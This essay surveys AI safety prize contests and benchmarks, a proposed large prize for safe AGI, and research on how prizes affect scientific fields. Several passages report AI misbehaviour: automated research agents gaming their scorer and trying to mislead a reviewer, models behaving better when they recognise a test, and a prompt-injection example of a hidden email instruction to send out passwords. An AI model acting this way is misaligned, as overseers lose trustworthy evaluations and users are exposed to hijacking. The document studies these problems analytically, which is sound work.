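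According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, people sent in 197 proposals. The center awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, but no $50,000 prizes. It judged the entries itself and said it had made many fuzzy judgement calls, its standards had shifted slightly between the first and second halves of the contest, and it had no time to correct mistakes. The number and quality of the entries surprised the center, but most explored approaches it had already thought of. It had also underestimated how often different people would have the same ideas.

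A major purpose of the Alignment Research Center's contest, besides finding new ideas, was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing. One participant later wrote that most of the value came from watching how the center proposes a strategy and then tries to break it. Marks went on to co-write a 2024 paper about language models that tamper with their own rewards. The contest made less progress on the problem itself, because the center had a counterexample to each main family of proposals. Later in 2022, the center turned to approaches based on its paper about the presumption of independence, which means treating two quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise.

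### Tasks on which larger models do worse

The organisers of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a group of language-model researchers that included Ian McKenzie and Ethan Perez, asked for important tasks on which language models get worse as they grow. Larger models do better at most tasks, and the exceptions may reveal that training is teaching them something harmful. Entrants supplied a set of test questions, preferably about 1,000. The organisers measured how models of different sizes did on the questions, whereas judging an ELK proposal meant finding a flaw in an argument. An anonymous panel also reviewed the entries.

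In one winning task, the prompt redefines π as 462 and the model must give its first digit, which is now 4. Larger models were more likely to answer 3 because they had memorised 3.14159 more strongly. The organisers attributed the results on several other winning tasks to the same cause, with patterns learned in training overriding the prompt.

The $250,000 pool consisted of one grand prize of $100,000, five second prizes of $20,000 and ten third prizes of $5,000. After two rounds the organisers had awarded 11 third prizes and nothing higher, leaving nearly four-fifths of the money unspent. They said they had not found the kind of robust, major problem with long-term relevance that would deserve a grand prize.

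Later results justified their caution. In hindsight neglect, another winning task, the model reads about a bet and says whether taking it was a good decision. For example, a bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $10 loses $89 on average, so taking it is a bad decision even if the person wins. The prompt began with solved examples in which every good bet had won and every bad bet had lost. Larger models learned this misleading pattern and judged each bet by its outcome. But when OpenAI tested GPT-4 on the task in 2023, it got nearly every question right. A hackathon team had already raised an older model's accuracy from 35% to 81% just by adding an instruction to think step by step.

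Researchers at Google tested all 11 winning tasks on PaLM, which they had trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. As model size increased, performance fell and then recovered on six tasks, and kept falling on only four. The contest's organisers objected that an early version of the study had altered some prompts, for example by adding a worked example that gave the model a hint, and the Google team revised the study. Recovery can also be partial, with a model improving on a task but still doing worse than random guessing.

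The contest therefore mostly found mistakes that larger models later stopped making. The organisers had hoped to find much more, but the result is a useful warning against extrapolating a trend from a few model sizes, and $55,000 seems a fair price for it.

### Benchmarks for safety

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, opened SafeBench in March 2024 with money from the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. It gave entrants eleven months to submit a benchmark, a standard test that lets researchers compare models. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* explains that a panel judged how clearly each benchmark assessed safety, how much good would come from progress on it, and how easily others could evaluate the results. Eight of the almost 100 entries won:

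| Benchmark | What it tests | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Whether attackers can hijack an AI agent through text that it reads | $50,000 |
| BackdoorLLM | Hidden triggers that make a model misbehave | $50,000 |
| Cybench | Hacking skill, on 40 professional-level tasks | $50,000 |
| BioLP-bench | Finding and correcting errors in biology lab instructions | $20,000 |
| CVE-Bench | Exploiting 40 critical flaws in real web applications | $20,000 |
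| JailBreakV | Whether attacks on text models also work on models that read images | $20,000 |
| Poser | Detecting deceptive models by looking only at their internals | $20,000 |
| Situational Awareness Dataset | What a model knows about itself and its situation | $20,000 |

AgentDojo tests whether AI assistants resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, a danger any user could face. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise their email when one message contains a hidden instruction to send the user's passwords to a stranger. The benchmark has 97 realistic tasks and more than 600 security tests. It also records whether the assistant does its job, because otherwise an assistant could get a perfect score by refusing to read email.

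By the time of the award, the American and British governments' AI safety institutes and Anthropic had all used Cybench, one of the winners, to evaluate frontier models. This is a better practical result than any from the earlier contests, but it is hard to tell how much the prize contributed. Invariant Labs, which developed AgentDojo with the university ETH Zurich, had released the benchmark and presented it at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, before it won. Its developers may have had the contest in mind while building it, but they had plenty of other reasons to build it.

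Several of the winning benchmarks also measure dangerous abilities. A model that improves on Cybench or CVE-Bench has become better at hacking, which doesn't make it safer. Developers need to know about these abilities before they release a model, but they could also use the same tests to train a model to have them. The Center for AI Safety acknowledges that BioLP-bench could be used in both ways.

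### Contests since 2025

In 2025 OpenAI and Amazon ran contests in attacking and defending AI systems. OpenAI invited people to find undiscovered flaws in gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. The participant ndurner reports in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* that there were more than 600 entries and that jurors from leading AI laboratories volunteered their time. Amazon held a tournament in which some teams tried to make AI coding assistants produce unsafe output and others defended the assistants. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the defenders lost marks if their systems blocked harmless requests. Every team received $250,000 in sponsorship, along with computing credits, and the winners received more.

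Capability contests can be far larger. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes a competition, unrelated to the Alignment Research Center, for programs that solve visual puzzles. It drew 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams. The organisers could handle that many because a computer scored each entry on puzzles the entrants had never seen. They also accepted research papers, which people have to read, and received 90, up from 47 the year before.

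### When an entry costs a few dollars

AI agents can now produce alignment research of the kind these contests asked people for. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ten known faults to fix in small language models, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes). Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly read the others' results, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score.

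The scoring is worth copying because it kept agents from winning by doing very well on the easy tests and ignoring a hard one. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. A model that starts at 60% and reaches 80% after training has closed half the gap. The researchers then combined the results from the three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the n results together and takes the nth root. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third has an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero.

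For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours on their own proposals, which covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers received $150 an hour. At $4 an hour, running five agents for the full 48 hours cost $960, excluding the chips used for training. That is slightly less than the prize for one honourable mention in the ELK contest.

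The comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The top score is likely to be partly luck, as with the exam candidate in Garrabrant's post. If 150 equally good methods received scores with a typical random error of two points, the top one would look about five points better than it was. The team partly addressed this by testing the leading methods on a benchmark the agents had never seen, where the methods still beat the untrained model for all ten faults. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it sells Claude, employs one of the three authors and supports another through a fellowship.

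The researchers' monitoring system flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 cases the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, in ten it had built training data that imitated the benchmark, and in eight it had tried to mislead the automated reviewer that approved its plans. Some cases involved more than one of these. Only one flagged method, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three for the fault it targeted. A contest organiser can prevent most of this cheating by limiting entries per person and rerunning the leading methods. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the low rate may not last.

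Contests without an automatic score have a bigger problem, because judges must read the entries. At an hour each, one judge would need 40 working weeks to read 1,601 proposals. Many would be nearly the same, since 98% of the agents' methods for sycophancy used one basic approach. The ELK judges noticed the same convergence among people, but they had only 197 proposals to read. Mathematicians already face a similar reading load with OpenAI's 722 manuscripts.

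Judges may also miss errors in the entries. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that much alignment research consists of fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. Automated work on these tasks could look compelling and still contain critical errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive. ELK is a clear example. Its judges had to imagine how each proposal might fail, and a polished proposal with a subtle flaw would have been the hardest to reject. Judges could ask an AI system for help, but a system similar to the one that wrote the entry may overlook the same mistake.

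Cheap agents therefore weaken the case for a contest in which entrants improve a known score, since a sponsor could run the agents instead. They strengthen the case for contests like SafeBench, because agents need a good benchmark before they can improve on it. Chen and colleagues list unknown or rare failures as the first weakness of their approach, since without a benchmark the agents have no score to improve. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a search for such failures.

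### Prizes or grants

A contest pays for work already done, so it can reward someone whom no grant committee would have picked in advance. John Maxwell had no affiliation when he won $2,000 in the first round of the AI Alignment Prize, and the judges said they weren't fans of his overall proposal but liked the philosophical ideas in it. Four years later the Alignment Research Center gave him another $2,000 for an idea about ELK. Sponsors can also keep their money if the results disappoint, as the organisers of the Inverse Scaling Prize did.

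Entrants bear the cost of the work that the prizes don't cover. The ELK contest paid an average of about $1,400 per proposal, counting those that won nothing. That covers nine hours of work at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their researchers. SafeBench paid about $2,500 per entry, or 17 hours, which is too little time to build a benchmark with 97 tasks and 600 security tests. Universities and companies had already paid most of the entrants' salaries. Such contests rely on grants and wages from elsewhere, so they are least attractive to the unknown outsiders they are supposed to reach.

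The problem is worse for longer projects. A researcher who gave up a year of the Future of Life Institute's $80,000 fellowship to enter a contest with SafeBench's odds of about 8% would need a prize of $1 million to break even on average. Most people would want more, since they would still have a 92% chance of earning nothing. Prizes therefore suit work that takes a few days or weeks, or work that somebody has nearly finished, like Garrabrant's post. AI agents reduce the work of entering, but only for problems they can already handle.

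Grants can pay for the years in between. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, invited proposals for about $40 million of technical safety research, more than 60 times what the four contests paid in total. That July the UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund with grants of up to £1 million. Fellowships work similarly, and Chen did the research on automated agents as an Anthropic fellow. The weakness of all these programmes is that funders pay whether or not the research succeeds, and must choose whom to support from their reputations and plans.

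Some sponsors combine prizes with other support. Amazon gave each team $250,000, so students could afford to compete and still had a reason to win. ALTER told entrants in 2023 that the winner might also get a research job. In December 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended $6.3 million in grants over three years to the Forecasting Research Institute for future research, and in 2023 it gave the institute a $75,000 prize for a tournament on existential risks.

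## The proposal for a large prize for a safe AI system

None of the four alignment contests paid more than $50,000 for a single entry. A much larger prize might attract people who wouldn't enter for that amount, and several people have suggested offering millions or even billions of dollars. One detailed proposal, posted on an online forum by early 2024, is for a prize of at least $10 million for techniques that make artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe. AGI usually means a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can.

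The author considered sending the idea to XPRIZE, an American foundation that offers large prizes for meeting set goals. In December 2026 XPRIZE was running or raising money for contests on subjects such as water scarcity, healthy ageing and communication with other species, but none on AI safety.

### What the prize would pay for

Entrants would have four years to submit a safety technique, described in enough detail for a skilled engineer to use it. A participating company would pay if it used the technique in an AGI or near-AGI product for at least three months and saw no sign of misalignment or other safety problems. A technique in a near-AGI product would earn a smaller prize, plus a second prize if it also worked in AGI within four years of the deadline. At least $5 million would be available to a single person or team. If five companies joined, each might owe $2 million.

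The proposal includes several safeguards:

- Ideas that are already public, or that a sponsoring company has already developed in private, do not count.
- A change that makes a product perform better without making it safer does not count either.
- Companies can, after consulting the judges, refuse a prize for a technique that improves both safety and performance if they think it would be dangerous to admit using it.
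- Three independent judges have the final word on who gets how much, and neither they nor their immediate families can win.

Paying for techniques that companies use has an advantage over the ELK contest, which judged proposals on paper. But the company would have to report honestly whether it had used an outsider's idea and whether its product had misbehaved. The author admits this and expects companies to be honest because the sums are so small. Companies plausibly wouldn't lie over the prize money, but a company that reported signs of misalignment in its main product could lose far more than $2 million in sales, so it would have a strong reason to report three months without misbehavior.

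The author also concedes that three months of good behaviour would indicate alignment but not prove it, and that the prize could not stop someone else from releasing a dangerous system.

### Yudkowsky's remark

The idea came from a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects AGI to kill everyone unless researchers solve alignment first. *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) gives his reasons in 43 points. Most of point 40 is an argument that a funder can't pay famous geniuses from other fields $5 million each and expect great alignment work. They made their names in fields where it quickly becomes clear which results are good, he wrote, and neither they nor the funder could tell good alignment work from bad.

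He saw more hope, though "not significant hope", in separating two kinds of payment. One was a credible promise to "pay big money retrospectively for good work", whoever produced it. The other was money paid in advance to people who might produce good work later.

This is weak support for a large prize. Two points earlier, Yudkowsky had written that the AI safety field could not recognise real progress if it happened, and that a billion dollars would produce "mostly noise". A retrospective prize depends on judges who can recognise progress. He also thought that the first major failure of a powerful system might kill everyone, in which case running AGI for three months to test its safety would be reckless. The forum proposal would reward a product that appears to behave safely, rather than the good research he wanted to reward.

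### Offers of a billion dollars

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, asked what alignment result or product would deserve a $1 billion prize. In a passage quoted in the forum post *What’s an AI alignment result or product ...*, he wrote that funders concerned with the long-term future would be excited to fund a well-designed prize. He expected the design to take a lot of work, because the rules would have to give entrants a clear goal while preventing spurious wins.

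In autumn 2022, a researcher at the organisation Rethink Priorities spent about 16 hours estimating how much work such a prize would attract. The estimate started from the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, which had attracted, at a rough guess, seven million hours of work in about 20 years. All AI safety research until then had taken about 3.1 million hours.

| Result of the prize | Attention compared with the Millennium Prizes | Hours of research | Cost per hour if the prize is $1 billion | Cost per hour if the prize is $100 million |
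|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middling success | 1/40 | 175,000 | $5,700 | $570 |
| Great success (about a 5% chance) | 1/4 | 1.75 million | $570 | $57 |

The last column assumes that the smaller prize would attract as much work. The researcher thought this was roughly right, and would have been surprised if $1 billion drew many more entries than $100 million. All the figures also assume that somebody wins. If nobody does, the sponsor pays almost nothing for the hours worked, but Rethink Priorities worried that an unpaid prize would damage the reputation of a young field.

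The comparison with mathematics is probably too generous, because solving a Millennium problem brings enormous prestige among mathematicians and no alignment problem has that status yet. The researcher later accepted the prestige of Millennium problems as a reason to lower the estimate.

A 2026 essay, *pulling on ai safety with money*, proposes committing billions of dollars to specific outcomes after experts put a price on each one. Its examples are $1.2 billion for an automatic way to trace which parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour, and $80 million for an hour's meeting between a safety expert and the president. The second example shows how easily a sponsor could pay for the wrong thing, since a meeting is easy to verify but may change nothing.

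The essay proposes spending a few million dollars on designing the prize before promising anything. The precedent is a $1.5 billion commitment by donors to subsidise pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. The essay cites an estimate from Claude that planning this commitment cost one to two million dollars, or about 0.1% of the total.

### Why three good months prove little

A system with a harmful goal has a reason to behave well during a test, because its developers might retrain it or switch it off if it fails. In 2025 Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, worked with OpenAI to train models not to break rules covertly. The trained models broke rules covertly much less often. But they also recognised more often that they were being tested, and the researchers found evidence that recognising this made them behave better. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear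 in ordinary use.

Testing also has a more general limit. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a nonprofit whose founders include cryptographers, calls testing crucial for finding failures but points out that tests can't establish that an important class of problems is absent.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 systems enter for the prize and 10% of them are safe. If the test passes 95% of the safe systems and 10% of the unsafe ones, then 95 safe systems and 90 unsafe ones pass, so only about 51% of the passing entries are safe. The table shows how the result changes if the test catches more or fewer unsafe systems.

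| Unsafe systems that pass | Safe entries passing | Unsafe entries passing | Share of passing entries that are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95 | 855 | 10% |
| 50% | 95 | 450 | 17% |
| **10%** | **95** | **90** | **51%** |
| 1% | 95 | 9 | 91% |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 1 | 99% |

In the top row, the unsafe systems pass as often as the safe ones, perhaps because every unsafe system recognises the test. Passing then gives the judges no information, and 10% of the systems that pass are safe, the same share as before the test.

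The result also depends on what share of the entries are safe. If only 1% are, a passing entry has about a 49% chance of being safe, even if the test passes just 1% of unsafe systems. The share could plausibly be that low. Singh, in *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?*, quotes Anthropic's Evan Hubinger as saying in September 2026 that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses people. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, believed that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough.

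Judges could test every entry twice. In the original example, a second test with the same error rates would raise the share of passing systems that are safe from 51% to 91% if the errors in the two tests were unrelated. They would probably be related, because a system that passed the first test by recognising it would likely recognise the second.

Three months is also short for a system that isn't hiding anything. A system with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious failure each day has a 91% chance of getting through three months without one, a 69% chance of getting through a year, and a less than 3% chance of getting through ten years.

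A sponsor could ask experts to examine the technique instead of observing the system, but the experts may not agree. For example, Russell proposed that a system should be uncertain about what people want, and so let them switch it off. Yudkowsky and others think they have refuted this as a solution, but Russell reportedly does not accept the refutation. In a discussion of *Convincing All Capability Researchers*, a proposal to pay leading AI researchers large sums to work on alignment, one reader predicted that a thousand of them would come up with reasons to think they had solved it without understanding why it was hard. Another expected an entrant to insist that the judge couldn't prove the idea would fail, and the judge to reply that the entrant couldn't prove it would work.

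### Who would change course for the money

The forum proposal would pay in full only if a company put AGI into use within eight years of the prize's opening. This would give safety researchers a financial interest in AGI arriving soon. Someone whose technique revealed a danger that led a company not to release its product would earn nothing. A $5 million prize would have a tiny effect on the speed of development, but a prize of billions for the first safe AGI would pay people to race towards a system that many of them fear. A Rethink Priorities researcher saw a related danger, that outsiders could tackle hard problems in advanced AI without understanding the risks and end up making systems more capable. The researcher called this important but had no solution.

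The smaller sum would matter little to the companies themselves. The largest take in tens of billions of dollars a year. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, a $2 million share of the prize is less than an hour's revenue, and even $1 billion is only 18 days' revenue. Investors already offer far more for the same goal. Safe Superintelligence Inc., founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, describes a safe superintelligence as its only product. It has reportedly raised $8 billion, according to Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* That is 800 times the proposed prize. Money hasn't been enough to solve the problem so far, though most of that investment is recent.

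Independent researchers are more likely to respond to a prize, so Delaney, in *AI safety prizes*, suggests limiting some awards to people outside the leading AI companies. But Marie Buhl, a colleague of the Rethink Priorities researcher, doubted that the people most attracted by money would be the best researchers, since established computer scientists already earn well and would have to interrupt other work to compete.

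Low odds of winning could deter entrants, as they do in smaller contests. If developing a technique costs $500,000 and gives a 2% chance of winning, a $5 million prize is far too small. Entrants would need a $25 million prize to break even on average. *pulling on ai safety with money* suggests that investors could pay contestants' costs in return for a share of the winnings. This would help people with good ideas and no savings, but investors would face the same odds.

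People sometimes enter contests on worse terms. In the Ansari XPRIZE, 26 teams spent more than $100 million competing for a $10 million prize for the first private crewed spacecraft to reach space twice within two weeks. Entrants could also hope for fame and a future business, and the winning technology later went to the space tourism company Virgin Galactic. Safety researchers would often have less to sell afterwards, because preventing harm is under-rewarded.

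Grants avoid this gamble. By February 2026, Britain's Alignment Project had grown to more than £27 million and had chosen its first 60 projects, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The forum proposal's $10 million would pay for about eight of the fund's largest grants. OpenAI alone gave $7.5 million, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. That is more than three times what each company would contribute under the proposal. OpenAI also said it wanted to support research that would matter even if today's dominant methods stopped working. A prize for techniques already used in products would mostly not reward such research.

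Delaney adds that prizes discourage people from sharing early results, so rival teams waste time repeating each other's work. To counter this, he proposes smaller prizes for partial results and promising failures, provided the winners publish them.

### Prizes for parts of the problem

Delaney considered a prize of perhaps billions of dollars that a diverse panel of safety researchers would award once they agreed, with a high degree of certainty, that alignment was solved. He preferred smaller prizes because he expects progress to come in many steps. He was also pessimistic about describing a solution to alignment precisely enough for a technical prize, and thought other kinds of safety work were better suited to one:

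| Possible target | How judges could check an entry | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|
| A device that lets a data centre run AI models but not train them | Test a prototype against fixed limits on cost and quality | A way round the device that somebody finds later |
| A weak AI model that supervises a stronger one | Count the malicious actions it catches from a model that researchers made misaligned on purpose | Kinds of misbehaviour that the researchers did not think of |
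| The hidden trigger in a model that organisers have tampered with | Compare the answer with what the organisers did | Faults that nobody put there deliberately |

The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel have tried the last of these, with $50,000 in prizes. Delaney finds the hardware prizes the most promising because engineers know what they need and can specify it in detail. These prizes would make it easier to enforce limits on AI development, but would not align any system.

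Entrants can also game narrow targets. TruthfulQA, for example, tests whether a language model repeats common falsehoods, and its designers deliberately included many questions that GPT-3 got wrong. An entrant could get a better score without making a model more honest in general, either by starting from a model with different faults or by training one on the answers.

Rethink Priorities set three conditions for any question with a large prize. Nearly all alignment researchers should accept the question, the people expected to enter should like it, and someone very sceptical of such prizes should have looked for flaws in it. Rethink Priorities' researcher also passed on a suggestion to hold several $10 million contests instead of one for $100 million, so that mathematicians, philosophers and machine-learning engineers could each work on a question that suits them.

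Mathematical guarantees might be the best target where they are possible. RESI calls for developers to specify safety properties in advance and analyse the guarantees before they release a system, as cryptographers do for codes. Judges could check a proof without trusting the system's behaviour, though the proof would cover only the definition of safety and the assumptions its authors chose.

### Judges who can refuse, and payment that waits

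A sponsor who can't define success exactly should at least be free to keep the money. XPRIZE has done this in more than one contest. XPRIZE (2026) announced $4.55 million in awards at the end of its $11 million wildfire competition, though it may have awarded some of the rest in earlier stages. It gave five teams a total of $1.05 million for "meaningful advances" in spotting fires from space and described the technical gaps that remained.

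Refusing to pay can also go badly. *pulling on ai safety with money* describes an earlier XPRIZE contest in which the organisers changed the rules midway, many teams dropped out, and nobody received the grand prize. Several finalists had met the objective criteria but failed a subjective judgement, and were furious. Entrants to an alignment prize would need to know from the start that passing the tests might not be enough to win, which would make the prize less attractive.

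Delayed payment gives judges more evidence. A reader of Delaney's essay proposed a $1 billion fund that would reward whoever did most to make things go well in each of ten years. Ten juries would judge each year's work, one in each of the following ten years, and each would have $10 million to award. A technique from year 3 that looked excellent at first but failed in year 6 could win the early awards and lose the later ones, so a mistaken jury would waste only part of the money.

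A prize is worth less to the winner if it is paid later. Somebody who could earn 10% a year elsewhere would value $10 million in ten years at about $3.9 million today. Delaney argues that a sponsor with high investment returns could more than double the value of its money by paying later. Another reader answered that this works only if the sponsor expects better returns than the entrants do, since otherwise the entrants discount the prize at least as fast as the fund grows.

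Entrants must also trust that the sponsor will still exist when the prize is due. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund listed alignment prizes among the projects it wanted to support, and that November the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed. Delaney recommends holding the prize money in a reputable fund with very little risk of bankruptcy.

Delaney also posted the essay on a forum as OscarD (2026), where a reader named Austin suggested a yearly "Nobel prize for ai safety". A trusted panel would choose the best technical research, policy work and efforts to build the field. Austin thought prestige would be the main reward and money optional, but another reader replied that money can help a new prize gain prestige. The panel could wait several years before honouring research, as the Nobel committees do. Waiting is less useful for a prize that depends on an AGI product, because the public would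 be exposed to any hidden fault while the judges waited.

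## What prizes do to the fields that receive them

Supporters of AI safety prizes hope to bring new researchers into the field. Cooper, the mathematician who criticised the 2024 Nobel awards, fears that AI prizes also draw researchers into capability research. Economists and sociologists have tested whether prizes help other fields grow. Topics that win prizes tend to grow faster afterwards, but it is hard to tell how much of that growth the prizes cause, since judges may pick topics that would have grown anyway.

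### Growth after a prize

*Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2021) covers 405 prizes, including the Turing Award, that were awarded 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. The paper links each winner to every topic on which the winner had published at least ten papers, for a total of 11,539 prizewinning topics in 19 disciplines.

Many of these topics were already growing before the prize, so it would have been misleading to compare them with average ones. For each topic, the researchers instead found five others in the same discipline that had won nothing but had grown in the same way over the previous ten years. They matched the topics on six measures, and the two groups were statistically indistinguishable on all six in every year up to the prize. Ten years after it, the prizewinning topics were well ahead:

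| Yearly measure | Lead of prizewinning topics after ten years |
|---|---|
| Papers | 40% |
| Citations | 33% |
| Citations of the topic's leading scientists | 25% |
| Scientists who kept publishing on the topic | 55% |
| Scientists new to the topic | 37% |
| Scientists among the most cited 5% in the discipline | 47% |

The gap between prizewinning topics and their matches opened the year after the prize and reached 17% to 30% after five years, depending on the measure. Nearly half of the newcomers were just starting their careers. The gap is an average across topics, and only about 60% of the prizewinning topics outgrew their matches, when chance alone would give about 50%. A large minority therefore showed no visible gain.

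Prizes for recent work were associated with the most growth. When the honoured work was newer by one standard deviation (a measure of how much prizes typically differ), the gap in newcomers was about 14% larger and the gap in citations 15% larger. The citation gap was also about 5% larger for prizes confined to one discipline, and 2% larger for prizes that came with money.

### Why matching cannot show the cause

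Jin and colleagues describe their test as non-causal, because prize judges know things that can't be seen in a topic's past growth. Suppose a committee had honoured protein structure prediction in early 2021. AlphaFold2 had just won the CASP competition, so the topic was likely to boom with or without a prize. Another topic with the same record of papers and citations up to 2020 would have had no such breakthrough.

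An example with invented figures shows how much this could matter. Suppose prizes have no effect, promising topics grow by 80% over ten years, and other topics don't grow. If 75% of the prizewinning topics are promising but only 25% of the matched ones are, the prizewinning group grows by 60% on average and the matched group by 20%. The prizewinning topics end up 33% larger, the same as the real gap in citations.

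The researchers found evidence against one rival explanation, that the winning topics had more money. They examined 2,853 topics with grants from the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. Before the prize, the prizewinning topics had no more of this funding than their matches. Their funding stayed flat afterwards, yet they still grew faster. Other funders may have behaved differently.

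The data also match prizes to topics only loosely. They contain about four topics for every prize, and a winner may have written ten papers on a topic unrelated to the award. If prizes do attract researchers, the effect on the topic the judges meant to honour could be larger than these averages.

### What Fields medallists did next

John Charles Fields, the Canadian mathematician who proposed the Fields Medal, hoped it would encourage "further achievement on the part of the recipients". In *Prizes and Productivity*, Borjas and Doran (2013) tested this by comparing 47 medallists with 43 mathematicians who could plausibly have won. They drew these contenders from the winners of six other major prizes and kept the half whose early work had the highest citation rate.

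The comparison is unusually good because partly arbitrary rules decide who gets the Fields Medal. Mathematicians award it only every four years, to at most four people, all under 40. Oded Schramm was born three weeks too early to be eligible for the 2002 medal. His New York Times obituary said he would almost certainly have won it otherwise.

Before the medal year, medallists and contenders alike published three or four papers a year. Afterwards, the medallists published about 1.4 fewer a year than the contenders' record would predict. Excluding years in which a mathematician published nothing, the fall was 24%. The medallists also took on slightly fewer doctoral students, and their papers were less likely to be among the most cited in mathematics.

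About half of the 24% decline came from medallists changing subject. Before the medal year, roughly 5% of each group's papers were in fields far from the author's usual work. Afterwards, the share rose to 10% for the contenders and 25% for the medallists. Borjas and Doran estimate that the medal moved about 0.6 papers a year into unfamiliar fields, and that each of these took about 0.2 years longer to write. The extra time adds up to 12% of a mathematician's year.

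The extra exploration may be worth more than the papers the winners didn't write. Stephen Smale won the Fields Medal partly for work on shapes in many dimensions, then turned to pendulums and electrical circuits and helped build the mathematics of chaos theory. Prizes in other fields may affect their winners differently. Fields medallists are young and need no expensive equipment, while a prize in an experimental science might bring in grants that raise output. Other researchers found that economists published more after winning the John Bates Clark Medal, though Borjas and Doran suspect that its judges can often foresee who is about to do well.

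### Medals for farm machinery

The best historical evidence that inducement prizes work comes from English farming. From 1839 the Royal Agricultural Society of England held a show nearly every year and announced a year ahead which kinds of machine could win. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) matched 15,032 entries with a century of British patents.

The society tested machines strictly, often on working farms. In 1877 its judges withheld a gold medal for a machine that could bind sheaves of corn because no entry worked well enough. The American manufacturer Cyrus McCormick won it a year later with an improved model.

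In most years the society could choose machines that inventors were already improving, so, as in science, progress after a prize might have happened without it. But from 1856 to 1872 it followed a fixed three-year cycle, with prizes for machines that tilled and drained land one year, machines that grew and harvested crops the next, and machines that prepared crops and animal feed in the third. Inventors' progress is unlikely to have followed the same cycle by chance. A rise in patents for the category whose turn it was is therefore much better evidence of a prize's effect than growth in a field after a scientific prize.

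During those years, each additional medal on offer was associated with 8% more patents in its category, and a gold medal with 12% to 16% more. Doubling the prize money was associated with an increase of less than 1%. To gauge the patents' quality, Brunt and colleagues also counted only those whose owners later paid £50 to keep them in force. A gold medal was associated with 23% more of these, although this estimate became uncertain once the researchers accounted for cash prizes.

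The researchers found no sign that inventors had abandoned one kind of machine to work on another, which would have left the total unchanged. Patents also rose among people who never entered the shows. But some inventors may have held back their ideas until the right year, or patented more because they were about to show their machines to rivals. Over the whole century, the prizes had no clear effect on patents. The society also announced only 16 gold medals in all the years studied, so the estimates for 1856 to 1872 depend on very few medals.

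Entrants evidently wanted the publicity more than the cash, which on average covered only a third of the price of a machine. Over the century, doubling the number of cash prizes attracted 23% more entrants, while raising their average value attracted slightly fewer. This counts against putting all of a sponsor's money into one large alignment prize. The comparison is imperfect because a farm-machine maker could use a medal to sell more machines, while many safety researchers have no product to sell.

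The Royal Society of Arts had less success. *Prestige and Profit*, which covers several thousand of its prizes between 1750 and 1850, reports that inventors of commercially valuable items usually patented them and ignored the prizes. One likely reason is that the society at first refused to reward patented inventions, so inventors had to choose between a patent and a prize. The agricultural society allowed both. An AI company with a profitable safety method would face a similar choice if a contest required it to publish the details.

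### Credit for people who are already known

In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton described what he called the Matthew effect, the tendency of well-known scientists to get more credit than unknown ones for similar work. Prizes can strengthen this effect by honoring only some of a group of almost equally good people. Merton's example was the French Academy, which had only 40 seats and so always left out somebody who deserved one. Schramm was similarly deserving but left out in 2002.

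The effect of reputation on citations is hard to measure because well-known scientists may also write better papers. In *Matthew*, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012) studied papers that biologists had written before being appointed as investigators by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American research organisation whose appointments are highly prestigious. They paired each paper with a very similar one by a scientist who had nearly been appointed. An appointment can't improve a paper that already exists, so any later difference in citations should come from the author's new reputation.

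The honour brought a small increase in citations that soon faded. The increase was larger for papers in new areas of science and for winners who had been less well known. For papers in lower-profile journals, it was nearly twice as large, according to The Scientist. Readers seem to rely on an author's reputation mostly when they can't easily judge the work. So another award for Hinton would probably bring his old papers few extra citations, while an award to an unknown safety researcher might get that person's work read.

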